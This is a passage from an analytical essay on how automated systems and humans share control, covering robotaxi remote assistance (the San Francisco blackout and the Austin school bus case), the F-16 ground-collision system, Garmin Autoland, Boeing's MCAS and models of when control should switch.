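This defence depends on the car stopping safely. A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it, especially at night or just after a bend. Being able to change lanes helps if there is a hard shoulder to reach. As cars get better at stopping safely by themselves, they get closer to Level 4, where the driver takes over to avoid a delay and nobody's safety depends on her. That seems the right direction. Until a car reaches Level 4, its maker should have to show how often drivers fail to take over within the ten seconds and what happens when they do.

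Few people have been able to use a Level 3 car. Honda leased about a hundred in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system, which gives the driver ten seconds' notice to take over, in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed in 2024. China approved its first two models in December 2025, for limited routes. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its system, mainly because of cost and doubts about demand, and Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026 for similar reasons. These withdrawals are better evidence of what buyers will pay for than of whether handovers are safe. A system that works only on certain motorways in good conditions is hard to sell when a cheaper Level 2 system works on far more roads.

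Regulators have meanwhile made it easier to remove the driver. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. A car with nobody at the wheel can't rely on a ten-second takeover request, so it has to reach a safe state by itself every time, even if it can also ask a remote helper for advice.

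## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi has no driver to take over. When it can't determine what to do, it can send a question to an operations centre, where any free employee can answer. The industry calls this *remote assistance*. Friday had one user and a Level 3 car has one driver, but a fleet of robotaxis shares a pool of helpers, so how soon a car gets an answer depends on how many other cars have sent questions.

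In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies that run driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. They described the practice in some detail, but all seven refused to say how often remote staff help the vehicles.

### What a remote helper decides

The vehicle starts the request for help. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when one of Aurora's driverless trucks might request help. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars also request help as an extra check in situations they could confidently handle alone.

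The helper looks through the vehicle's cameras. At Zoox, helpers can also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the car is about to do. At Motional, the car proposes a plan, and the helper approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. At Waymo, helpers' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. They respond within seconds on average, then become available to help another car. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before a helper responds.

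All the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. The title of Waymo's public explanation, *Advice, not control* (2026), is accurate about the steering and brakes. Whether it is accurate about the decision to go depends on what the car does when nobody answers. If the car decides for itself, the helper is an adviser, but if it waits for a reply, the helper controls whether it goes, even though the car does all the driving.

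Tesla's helpers can drive. When advice and short nudges forwards or backwards have failed, a helper may take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. This gets a stuck car out of a bad place without waiting for somebody to reach it. (Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.)

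Remote driving has already caused crashes. In Austin in July 2025, a Tesla would not move forward, so a remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left and drove it up a kerb into a metal fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes a second Austin crash in January 2026, and Electrek (2026) reports a third in Houston, at 2 mph with minor damage. Nobody outside Tesla can work out a crash rate without knowing how many remote drives went well. But when a helper drives the car directly, the car has less chance to reject the helper's mistakes.

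### How much the distance matters

Senator Edward J. Markey also asked about latency, the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and helper. The table shows the figures from his office's later report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds to helpers in the US, 250 to helpers abroad |
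| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to helper, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figure |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, and the helper's reaction time adds to that distance. Latency therefore matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure for it.

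When a robotaxi asks for advice, the signal's travel time is a small part of the delay. The round trip to Waymo's helpers in the Philippines takes about a fifth of a second longer than the one to helpers in Arizona or Michigan, a difference Markey's office treats as a serious risk. If a helper takes ten seconds to study the scene, a cyclist can travel 50 metres in that time, so the car has to check the answer against the road wherever the helper is. The delay is much longer when no helper is free.

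### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a helper to confirm that it can go, a precaution Waymo introduced when it had far fewer cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

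In a filing to the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reports no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help began to far outnumber the usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which made the congestion worse. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

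The city's records show that the problems started earlier and lasted longer. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking other crews. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm met another stopped Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

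Waymo's hotline for emergency services, a second shared pool, was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about three and eight o'clock. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the number of stalled Waymo robotaxis as over 1,500, but Waymo's filing lists only 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The summary evidently counted stoppages of two minutes or more, of which the filing lists 1,593. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials gave the figure in stoppages at a public hearing. Some of the stoppages had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

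People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that over 96 per cent of the stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. Neither figure shows how long the cars were stopped, and Waymo declined to disclose this at the hearing. The 7,000 successes would presumably include any car that blocked a junction for half an hour before crossing it.

### Why a pool that is usually big enough fails

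In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Suppose each helper handles a request in 30 seconds, so together they clear 140 a minute. If one event makes every car ask for help once within ten minutes, an average of 300 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 160 a minute.

The backlog grows more slowly over time because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. After ten minutes, about 1,000 cars are waiting. The backlog levels off at 1,600, when the 1,400 cars still driving send requests only as fast as the helpers can answer them. By then each car waits more than 11 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give, even though all the helpers are at their desks and working as fast as ever.

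The same 70 people would seem more than enough on a normal day, but a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to ask for help at the same time. When requests are unrelated and each car asks once an hour, an average of 50 requests arrive each minute, and chance will seldom push the number above 75. A manager who staffed for twice that usual load would look cautious. A larger fleet makes unrelated requests more predictable, but it does not smooth out the surge from a blackout.

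Remote staff answer more slowly at the same times that waiting does more harm. A robotaxi that waits for two minutes on a quiet street bothers few people, but during a blackout it may be blocking a junction that an ambulance needs.

The example is not a reconstruction of what happened in San Francisco, and Waymo's figures suggest that its helpers should have coped better. Even if all 7,000 crossings had happened in one hour and each had needed one confirmation, 70 helpers taking 30 seconds per request could have handled the resulting 117 requests a minute. Perhaps the answers took much longer, cars sent several requests per junction, or few helpers were free for this kind of question. Waymo passes a request only to somebody certified to answer it, which can split one large pool into several small ones, and the helpers were also covering other cities. The company hasn't published enough to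 tell which explanation is right.

Waymo's filing also states that a car that requests help with a dark traffic signal waits until a helper handles the request, much as the first version of Friday waited for its user. The cars could usually cross these junctions safely without help, so the answers probably added little, and after 5 pm they were slow to arrive. The take-back rule would have ended the wait early. But sending every car across after two minutes would still be a crude remedy, because some of the requests may have been justified.

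### More staff, triage, fewer requests or a better fallback

The table applies several remedies to the example once the backlog has levelled off. The number waiting includes cars a helper is dealing with. The calculation assumes requests arrive evenly.

| Change | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 11 minutes |
| Twice as many helpers | 200 | 43 seconds |
| Each car asks half as often | 200 | 86 seconds |
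| Urgent requests first, if 1 in 20 is urgent | 1,600 | 30 seconds if urgent, 12 minutes otherwise |
| One answer for the whole area, so that each car asks only once an hour | 25 | 30 seconds |

Doubling the staff works surprisingly well, but it means paying another 70 people around the clock to cover a few bad evenings. The number of requests and the staff needed to handle them also grow with the fleet. With 20,000 cars, the same event would bring 2,000 requests a minute and occupy 1,000 helpers.

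Triage doesn't change the total delay, but shifts it to the cars that do the least harm by waiting. Waymo told the city's hearing that it had created such a system. To use it well, the company has to know which car is in front of an ambulance, but on 20 December the people who had that information were on hold with the company.

Reducing the number of requests addresses the cause more directly. Hundreds of cars were sending much the same request, so one answer could serve most of them. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they request help less often. But if somebody marks the wrong area, every car there acts on the same error. Marking regions this way also helps only with blackouts. After fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in the city's Presidio, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July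 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

The last option, pulling over, is a better fallback. If the 1,600 waiting cars in the example were parked at the kerb, the backlog would mainly affect their passengers. A Level 3 car's minimal risk manoeuvre may end with a stop in its lane, but a robotaxi that does this during a blackout obstructs traffic. Pulling over is a coordination change, like postponing the meeting, and it has to happen before the car is stuck in a jam. Waymo has therefore added an alert triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. If such an alert had led the company to clear its cars off the roads at 5 pm, the company would have gained almost an hour.

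Having robotaxis ask for help less often and retreat early looks like a better investment than keeping a large reserve of staff, since neither measure needs a workforce that grows with the fleet. A company would still need some spare helpers for emergencies nobody has planned for.

### The Austin school bus

In Austin three weeks later, a Waymo helper replied but gave the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

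Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

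A Waymo robotaxi sent a remote helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed while the Waymo waited. The helper replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

The incident limits what the companies can claim about their cars' ability to reject bad advice. When a helper suggests a path, the car can use its own sensors to check whether anything is in the way. In this case, the helper answered a factual question that the car had sent because its own reading was uncertain, and nothing was blocking the car's path. The car may be good at rejecting advice that would lead to a collision but still have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about what a flashing light means.

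A car could at least limit the effect of a helper's wrong answer by weighing it against its own estimate. Suppose the car is 70 per cent sure that the bus's signals are active, and that helpers get such questions wrong once in a hundred times. After one helper answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still about 2.3 per cent. The car should then go only if passing a bus that is picking up children is less than about 42 times as bad as waiting needlessly. It is surely much worse than that, so the car should wait. A second helper's independent "No" would cut the chance to about 1 in 4,000, but would take twice as much staff time.

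Markey's office asks whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether latency was to blame. The NTSB reports that the helper was in the United States but doesn't mention a licence. Latency is an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus and the stop arms were out throughout the exchange. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause.

Better answers from helpers would not have prevented all the school bus incidents. Waymo describes a separate software fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on, apparently without any advice from helpers. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025.

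On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles.

### The dispute over regulation

Waymo's case rests mainly on its safety record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. It can also point out that five human drivers passed the bus in Austin, two of them after the Waymo had stopped and sent remote staff a question about it. The company sees remote assistance as an extra precaution for a car that already drives safely.

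If the crash figures are right, they are a strong argument for the cars. They are little help in judging how the fleet performs in an emergency, because they don't count an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. They also don't settle what a company should do when it knows that its cars are breaking a particular law. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service in such a case.

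Markey mainly objects to the companies' secrecy. He argues that frequent requests for help would undermine their claims of autonomy. Waymo replies that the raw number of requests doesn't matter, because its cars resolve most of them themselves. That is a fair answer about how well the cars drive, but whether 70 helpers are enough depends on how many requests need a person and how sharply that number can rise.

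The blackout renewed calls for stricter regulation, Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, has called for federal regulation of remote operations. In spring 2026, Markey's office found no federal standards for them, and Markey asked the regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California already had a law, AB 1777, on how driverless cars must deal with emergency scenes.

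Several 2026 proposals concern who the helpers are. California's SB 1246 would require them to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence, according to a California Legislature analysis. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks* describes a bill that would let the transportation secretary set requirements for remote assistants. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced another bill on helpers' location, qualifications and latency.

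Such rules may be worthwhile for other reasons, such as data security, but they would have done little in either city. The helper in Austin was already in the United States, and the cars in San Francisco waited for minutes because of a queue. Markey's AV Safety Data Act is more relevant to the problem. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), it would require companies to report unplanned stoppages, which would let cities see how often and where they occur.

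Other proposals deal with emergencies directly. After the trouble on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor asked California to set statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

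The city's February filing had made a more demanding request, that companies write emergency plans, test them in exercises with local agencies, and update them as their fleets grow. Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's new rules needed to address. The city has the better argument, because remote staff who can handle today's fleet may not be able to handle a larger one, and Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 cars. A useful exercise would have every car in a city request help at once and measure how long the slowest responses take.

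## Aircraft systems that take control from the pilot

A fighter jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot can't wait or pull over, as a robotaxi can when it gets no answer, so it can save the pilot only by taking control without asking. The US Air Force has had a system that does this since 2014, and it has saved at least a dozen lives. Another system, on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted against pilots who were awake and flying, and 346 people died in two crashes.

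### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have blacked out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Most earlier systems warned pilots but relied on them to act. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) argued that any further large fall in accidents would need a system that also flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control to the pilot.

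That system, Auto GCAS, stores a map of ground heights. The War Zone's *Watch a Computer Save this G-Stricken F-16 Pilot from Certain Death* lists its other inputs as the jet's position, altitude, bank angle, speed, heading and weight. The system uses these to continuously predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground, as Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* explains. The pilot then regains control.

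The pilot can end the recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* also mentions an override. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* reports that the system locks the pilot's controls, but the operator and the manufacturer are better placed to know. The override protects a pilot who can see that the system is wrong, perhaps because of an error in its map. It also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery he needs, a risk the Air Force evidently accepts.

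Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a dive and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. His F-16 rolled upright, climbed and levelled off. His instructor saw this happen but could not tell at first whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. That is one more of each than the Air Force Research Laboratory had counted after a save in July 2020. The latest figure comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who put the total at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). (The extra pilot is presumably because one aircraft had two people in it.)

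These saves are unusually good evidence because an unconscious pilot four seconds from the ground would certainly have crashed without the system. The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such F-16 deaths, but confirming that figure would require counting the crashes it failed to prevent as well as the saves. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) points out that the system can't move the throttle, so it may be unable to make a recovery that depends on reducing power.

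The F-35 got Auto GCAS in 2019, Israel is about to install it on its F-16s, and the US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

### Why it waits until the last moment

A simpler system might take over whenever the aircraft dived below a set altitude. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that earlier systems relied on altitude, which may not prevent a crash at high speed in a steep dive. A short calculation shows how large the problem is. If an aircraft at speed v in a dive of angle γ pulls up at n times the force of gravity, and its speed stays constant, the height it loses before levelling off is

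(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The table uses a speed of 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), a 5 g pull, level ground and one second to roll upright before pulling.

| Dive angle | Height needed to recover | Time to impact from that height without a recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 68 m | 1.6 s |
| 30° | 335 m | 2.7 s |
| 60° | 967 m | 4.5 s |

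A system that took over at a fixed height of 335 metres would act far too late in the steepest dive. If it took over at 967 metres instead, it would interrupt a pilot in the shallowest dive about 22 seconds before impact, when nearly any conscious pilot would still have the aircraft well under control. Taking over at a fixed number of seconds before impact would also be too late in some dives and too early in others, though by less, so the system has to predict the whole recovery.

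The take-back rule from the Electric Elves also supports a late takeover. Waiting does no harm until the last moment at which a recovery works, but waiting any longer would lose the pilot and the aircraft. Before that moment the pilot may still pull up, and usually knows better than the computer why the aircraft is so low. The system should therefore take over just before then, with a margin for errors in its map and its prediction. An earlier takeover would interrupt the strafing runs and low-level flights that Edwards Air Force Base says the designers wanted to leave alone, and pilots would soon want to switch the system off.

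Waiting as long as possible can also reduce false alarms, as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, because the computer collects more information before it decides. A warning must leave the pilot time to respond, but an automatic recovery can come several seconds later, when there is much less doubt that the pilot is in trouble.

### Emergency autoland in small aircraft

Garmin's Autoland flies and lands a small aircraft when the pilot can't. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button, and it starts by itself if the pilot does not touch the controls for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, broadcasts what it will do on the radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

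Auto GCAS doesn't have to determine why a pilot hasn't pulled up, because the aircraft should recover whatever the reason. Autoland has to determine whether the pilot is fit to fly, using indirect evidence. A pilot who touches nothing may be unconscious or simply letting the autopilot fly. A drop in cabin pressure is a sign that the pilot may soon be incapacitated. Without oxygen at 23,000 feet, people have only a few minutes of useful consciousness and may feel perfectly well as they lose it, so a system that activated only on request would often activate too late.

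Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, aboard a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland in February 2025. The aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. Autoland engaged, flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely.

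When Garmin's Emergency Autoland landed a King Air B200, its radio message announced "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated. Both had put on their oxygen masks immediately, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The operator's chief executive said that they chose to leave Autoland engaged, watched what it did and were ready to fly by hand if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why cabin pressure had failed. The chief executive also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function", which suggests that the pilots might have preferred to keep some of its help and do the rest themselves.

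The operator has an interest in describing this as good judgement, but other evidence supports part of its account. Another pilot told AIN that he heard someone on the emergency frequency report the loss of pressure, apparently through an oxygen mask. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio and cleared it to land on any runway.

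The landing is good evidence that Autoland can fly the aircraft down, but no evidence that it can recognise an incapacitated pilot, since the only two pilots it has taken over from in an emergency were both conscious. The mistake did little harm because the pilots could take control back. The message would have been better if it had reported only what the system could detect, that the cabin had lost pressure and Autoland was flying. A wrong message can mislead everyone on the ground about who is in charge for a long time, since one of the broadcasts gave 19 minutes to landing.

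### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), this change made the nose rise more easily than certification rules allow. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to correct the problem. When the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

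MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. According to the final report (2019) by the KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after the flaps came up. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

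Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot used the trim switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, MCAS stopped, but it started again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor reading was still high. A pilot who reversed only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time would leave the stabiliser half a degree further nose-down after every activation. Like Friday, which kept postponing the same meeting, MCAS took no account of its earlier actions. On older 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that for MCAS, so the most natural way to resist it had no effect on the stabiliser.

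Pilots could stop MCAS for good by switching off the electric trim, and a Lion Air crew with the same faulty reading had done so the day before the first crash. But Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual. After that crash, it told airlines about the system and the switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches but then couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air at high speed. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS acted again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in their final report (2022). The American NTSB objected that the report included too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't excuse a system that needed such a good response from the crew.

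The official investigations show how Boeing gave MCAS more authority than anyone had verified it could handle. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, with a limit of 0.6 degrees, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of regulators from ten authorities, found that the FAA had received information about these changes in fragments, which made their implications hard to recognise.

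Boeing's safety assessment relied on pilots to correct a faulty activation within a few seconds. It classed such an activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The KNKT found that Boeing therefore did not carry out the more rigorous failure analysis that a higher class would have required. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser movement alone. Nobody had tested how they would cope when a bad sensor also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. A full activation takes a little over nine seconds. According to a US House committee's report (2020), a Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

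Before the FAA lifted its ban on flying the 737 MAX in November 2020, Boeing changed the MCAS software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and do nothing if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling back on the column. Only the first change makes the system more capable, while the other two reduce its authority so that pilots can still control the aircraft when MCAS activates wrongly.

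### Who should have final authority

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), the NASA scientist Charles Billings set out the classic case for pilot authority. His first principle is that "the human operator must be in command", because the pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and needs the authority to ensure it. To stay in command, pilots must also be involved and informed, which they can't be if they don't know a system exists.

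Billings also gives practical reasons. Aircraft and weather can behave in ways that no designer has foreseen, and he wrote in 1991 that people handle such situations better than software. Software has since become far better at handling them. Pilots had also saved aircraft by flying them beyond their normal limits, though this caused some damage, and a system that strictly enforced those limits would have stopped them. He recommends soft limits, which pilots can exceed when necessary. He writes that automation must not become "insubordinate". It should not be able to cause a stall or fly the aircraft into the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then".

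Inagaki and Sheridan reply that a person who has no time to act is not in command in any useful sense. They compare a car that warns its driver of a hazard with one that brakes by itself. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents the crash if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds in time. Automatic braking needs only the first two. If the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangers and 99 per cent of failures to brake, and 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning in time, then

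- a warning prevents 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.70 = 66 per cent of crashes
- automatic braking prevents 0.95 × 0.99 = 94 per cent.

Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, since it removes a step that might fail. But a false alarm now brakes the car, and someone may run into the back of it. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this, and their formulas include the chance of a false alarm when the road is safe. They leave out how much more common safe moments are than dangerous ones, which heavily affects the decision. If there are 10,000 safe moments for every dangerous one and the computer misjudges 1 in 1,000 of the safe moments, there will be about ten false alarms for each dangerous moment, in which automatic braking will prevent 0.28 more crashes than a warning would. Automatic braking is then justified only if a needless stop does less than about a thirty-fifth of the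 harm of a crash. That is probably true of brief braking on an empty road, but less clearly true of an emergency stop in front of a lorry.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer could lock the wheel, or make it stiffer so that a determined driver could still steer. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a car that blocked their steering, although blocking it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them doing what they want. They propose letting the person take back control, which is close to Billings's soft limits.

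The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Billings himself wrote that if a task is too time-critical for people to do effectively, automation must do it. Auto GCAS performs a clear example of such a task, and it supports Inagaki and Sheridan. The pilot may be unconscious, a needless recovery usually causes little more than a few unpleasant seconds, and warnings have already proved insufficient. A warning can also fail when the pilot is conscious, as the stall warning did on Air France 447. The F-16 still lets the pilot override the system, as Billings would want, and the override seems worth keeping.

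MCAS supports Billings's view that pilots should stay in command. One faulty sensor could cause it to fly an aircraft into the ground, and Boeing had not told the Lion Air pilots that it existed. But MCAS is weak evidence that no machine should act on its own. Inagaki and Sheridan's computer checks whether the driver is already responding before it intervenes, whereas MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled back as hard as they could. MCAS also created the time pressure, because both aircraft that crashed had been flying normally apart from a faulty sensor reading.

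The King Air example supports a more modest conclusion: a mistaken takeover is tolerable if the people on board can reverse it. Designers who want a machine to act without consent should have to show how often it will wrongly take control and what happens to the aircraft when it does. For the second point, they should rely on the pilot's ability to override the machine only if someone has tested this with real pilots and all the alarms sounding.

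Responsibility doesn't move with control in any of these cases. The engineer Amy Pritchett notes in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* that under FAA rules the pilot in command remains legally responsible for the flight, however much automation is in use. The King Air's operator said the same rule gave the crew authority to leave Autoland engaged. The rule made sense for that crew because they could have taken over. It is much harder to defend when a pilot is responsible for the actions of software that the manufacturer never described.

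### When an override may fail

An override may work only some of the time, because the controls are slow, the machine resists or the person is confused, although people usually discuss it as if it either exists or doesn't. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a mathematical model of when control should switch.

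Suppose a machine has control. Let D be the extra future loss from leaving the machine in control instead of giving control to the person. An override succeeds with probability p. Let h be the person's loss from switching, for example in attention, and let a be the machine's. At each step the person can try to take over or do nothing, and the machine can offer to hand over or do nothing, which gives four combinations.

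| Person | Machine | Saving compared with neither acting |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Does nothing | 0 |
| Does nothing | Offers control | −a |
| Overrides | Does nothing | pD − h |
| Takes over | Offers control | D − h − a |

An offer of control is wasted if nobody accepts it. An override is better than doing nothing when pD is greater than h, and an agreed handover is better than doing nothing when D is greater than h + a. The handover is better than the override when (1 − p)D is greater than a, meaning that the expected loss from a failed override is greater than the loss from the machine's part in the switch.

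With h = 2, a = 1 and D = 5, the best choice depends on p.

| Chance that an override succeeds | Saving from an override | Saving from an agreed handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Agreed handover |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 2 | Override |

When the override is unreliable, it is worth giving something up to get the machine's cooperation. With these switching costs, an override can be the best choice only if p exceeds h/(h + a), which is two-thirds here. At p = 0.5 it is therefore never the best choice, however large D is. Banik and Hovakimyan derive the same threshold.

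The main theorem in *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) does not quite match the paper's table of costs. The paper explains the theorem as meaning that the machine should keep control whenever D is less than h/p. With p = 0.5, h/p is 4, so the machine would keep control when D is 3.5, even though an agreed handover would save 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. This mistake arises because the proof compares the handover with an override but never with doing nothing. Anyone using the model should calculate the savings directly and choose the option that saves the most.

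The two papers also define p differently. *Flip-Team* defines it as the chance that an attempted override works, while the other paper defines it as the chance that the person attempts one. The difference matters because a pilot whose override fails needs better controls, but one who never attempts an override may need an alarm. The proposed method of estimating p counts how often people intervene, so it would have produced a very high estimate for the Lion Air crew.

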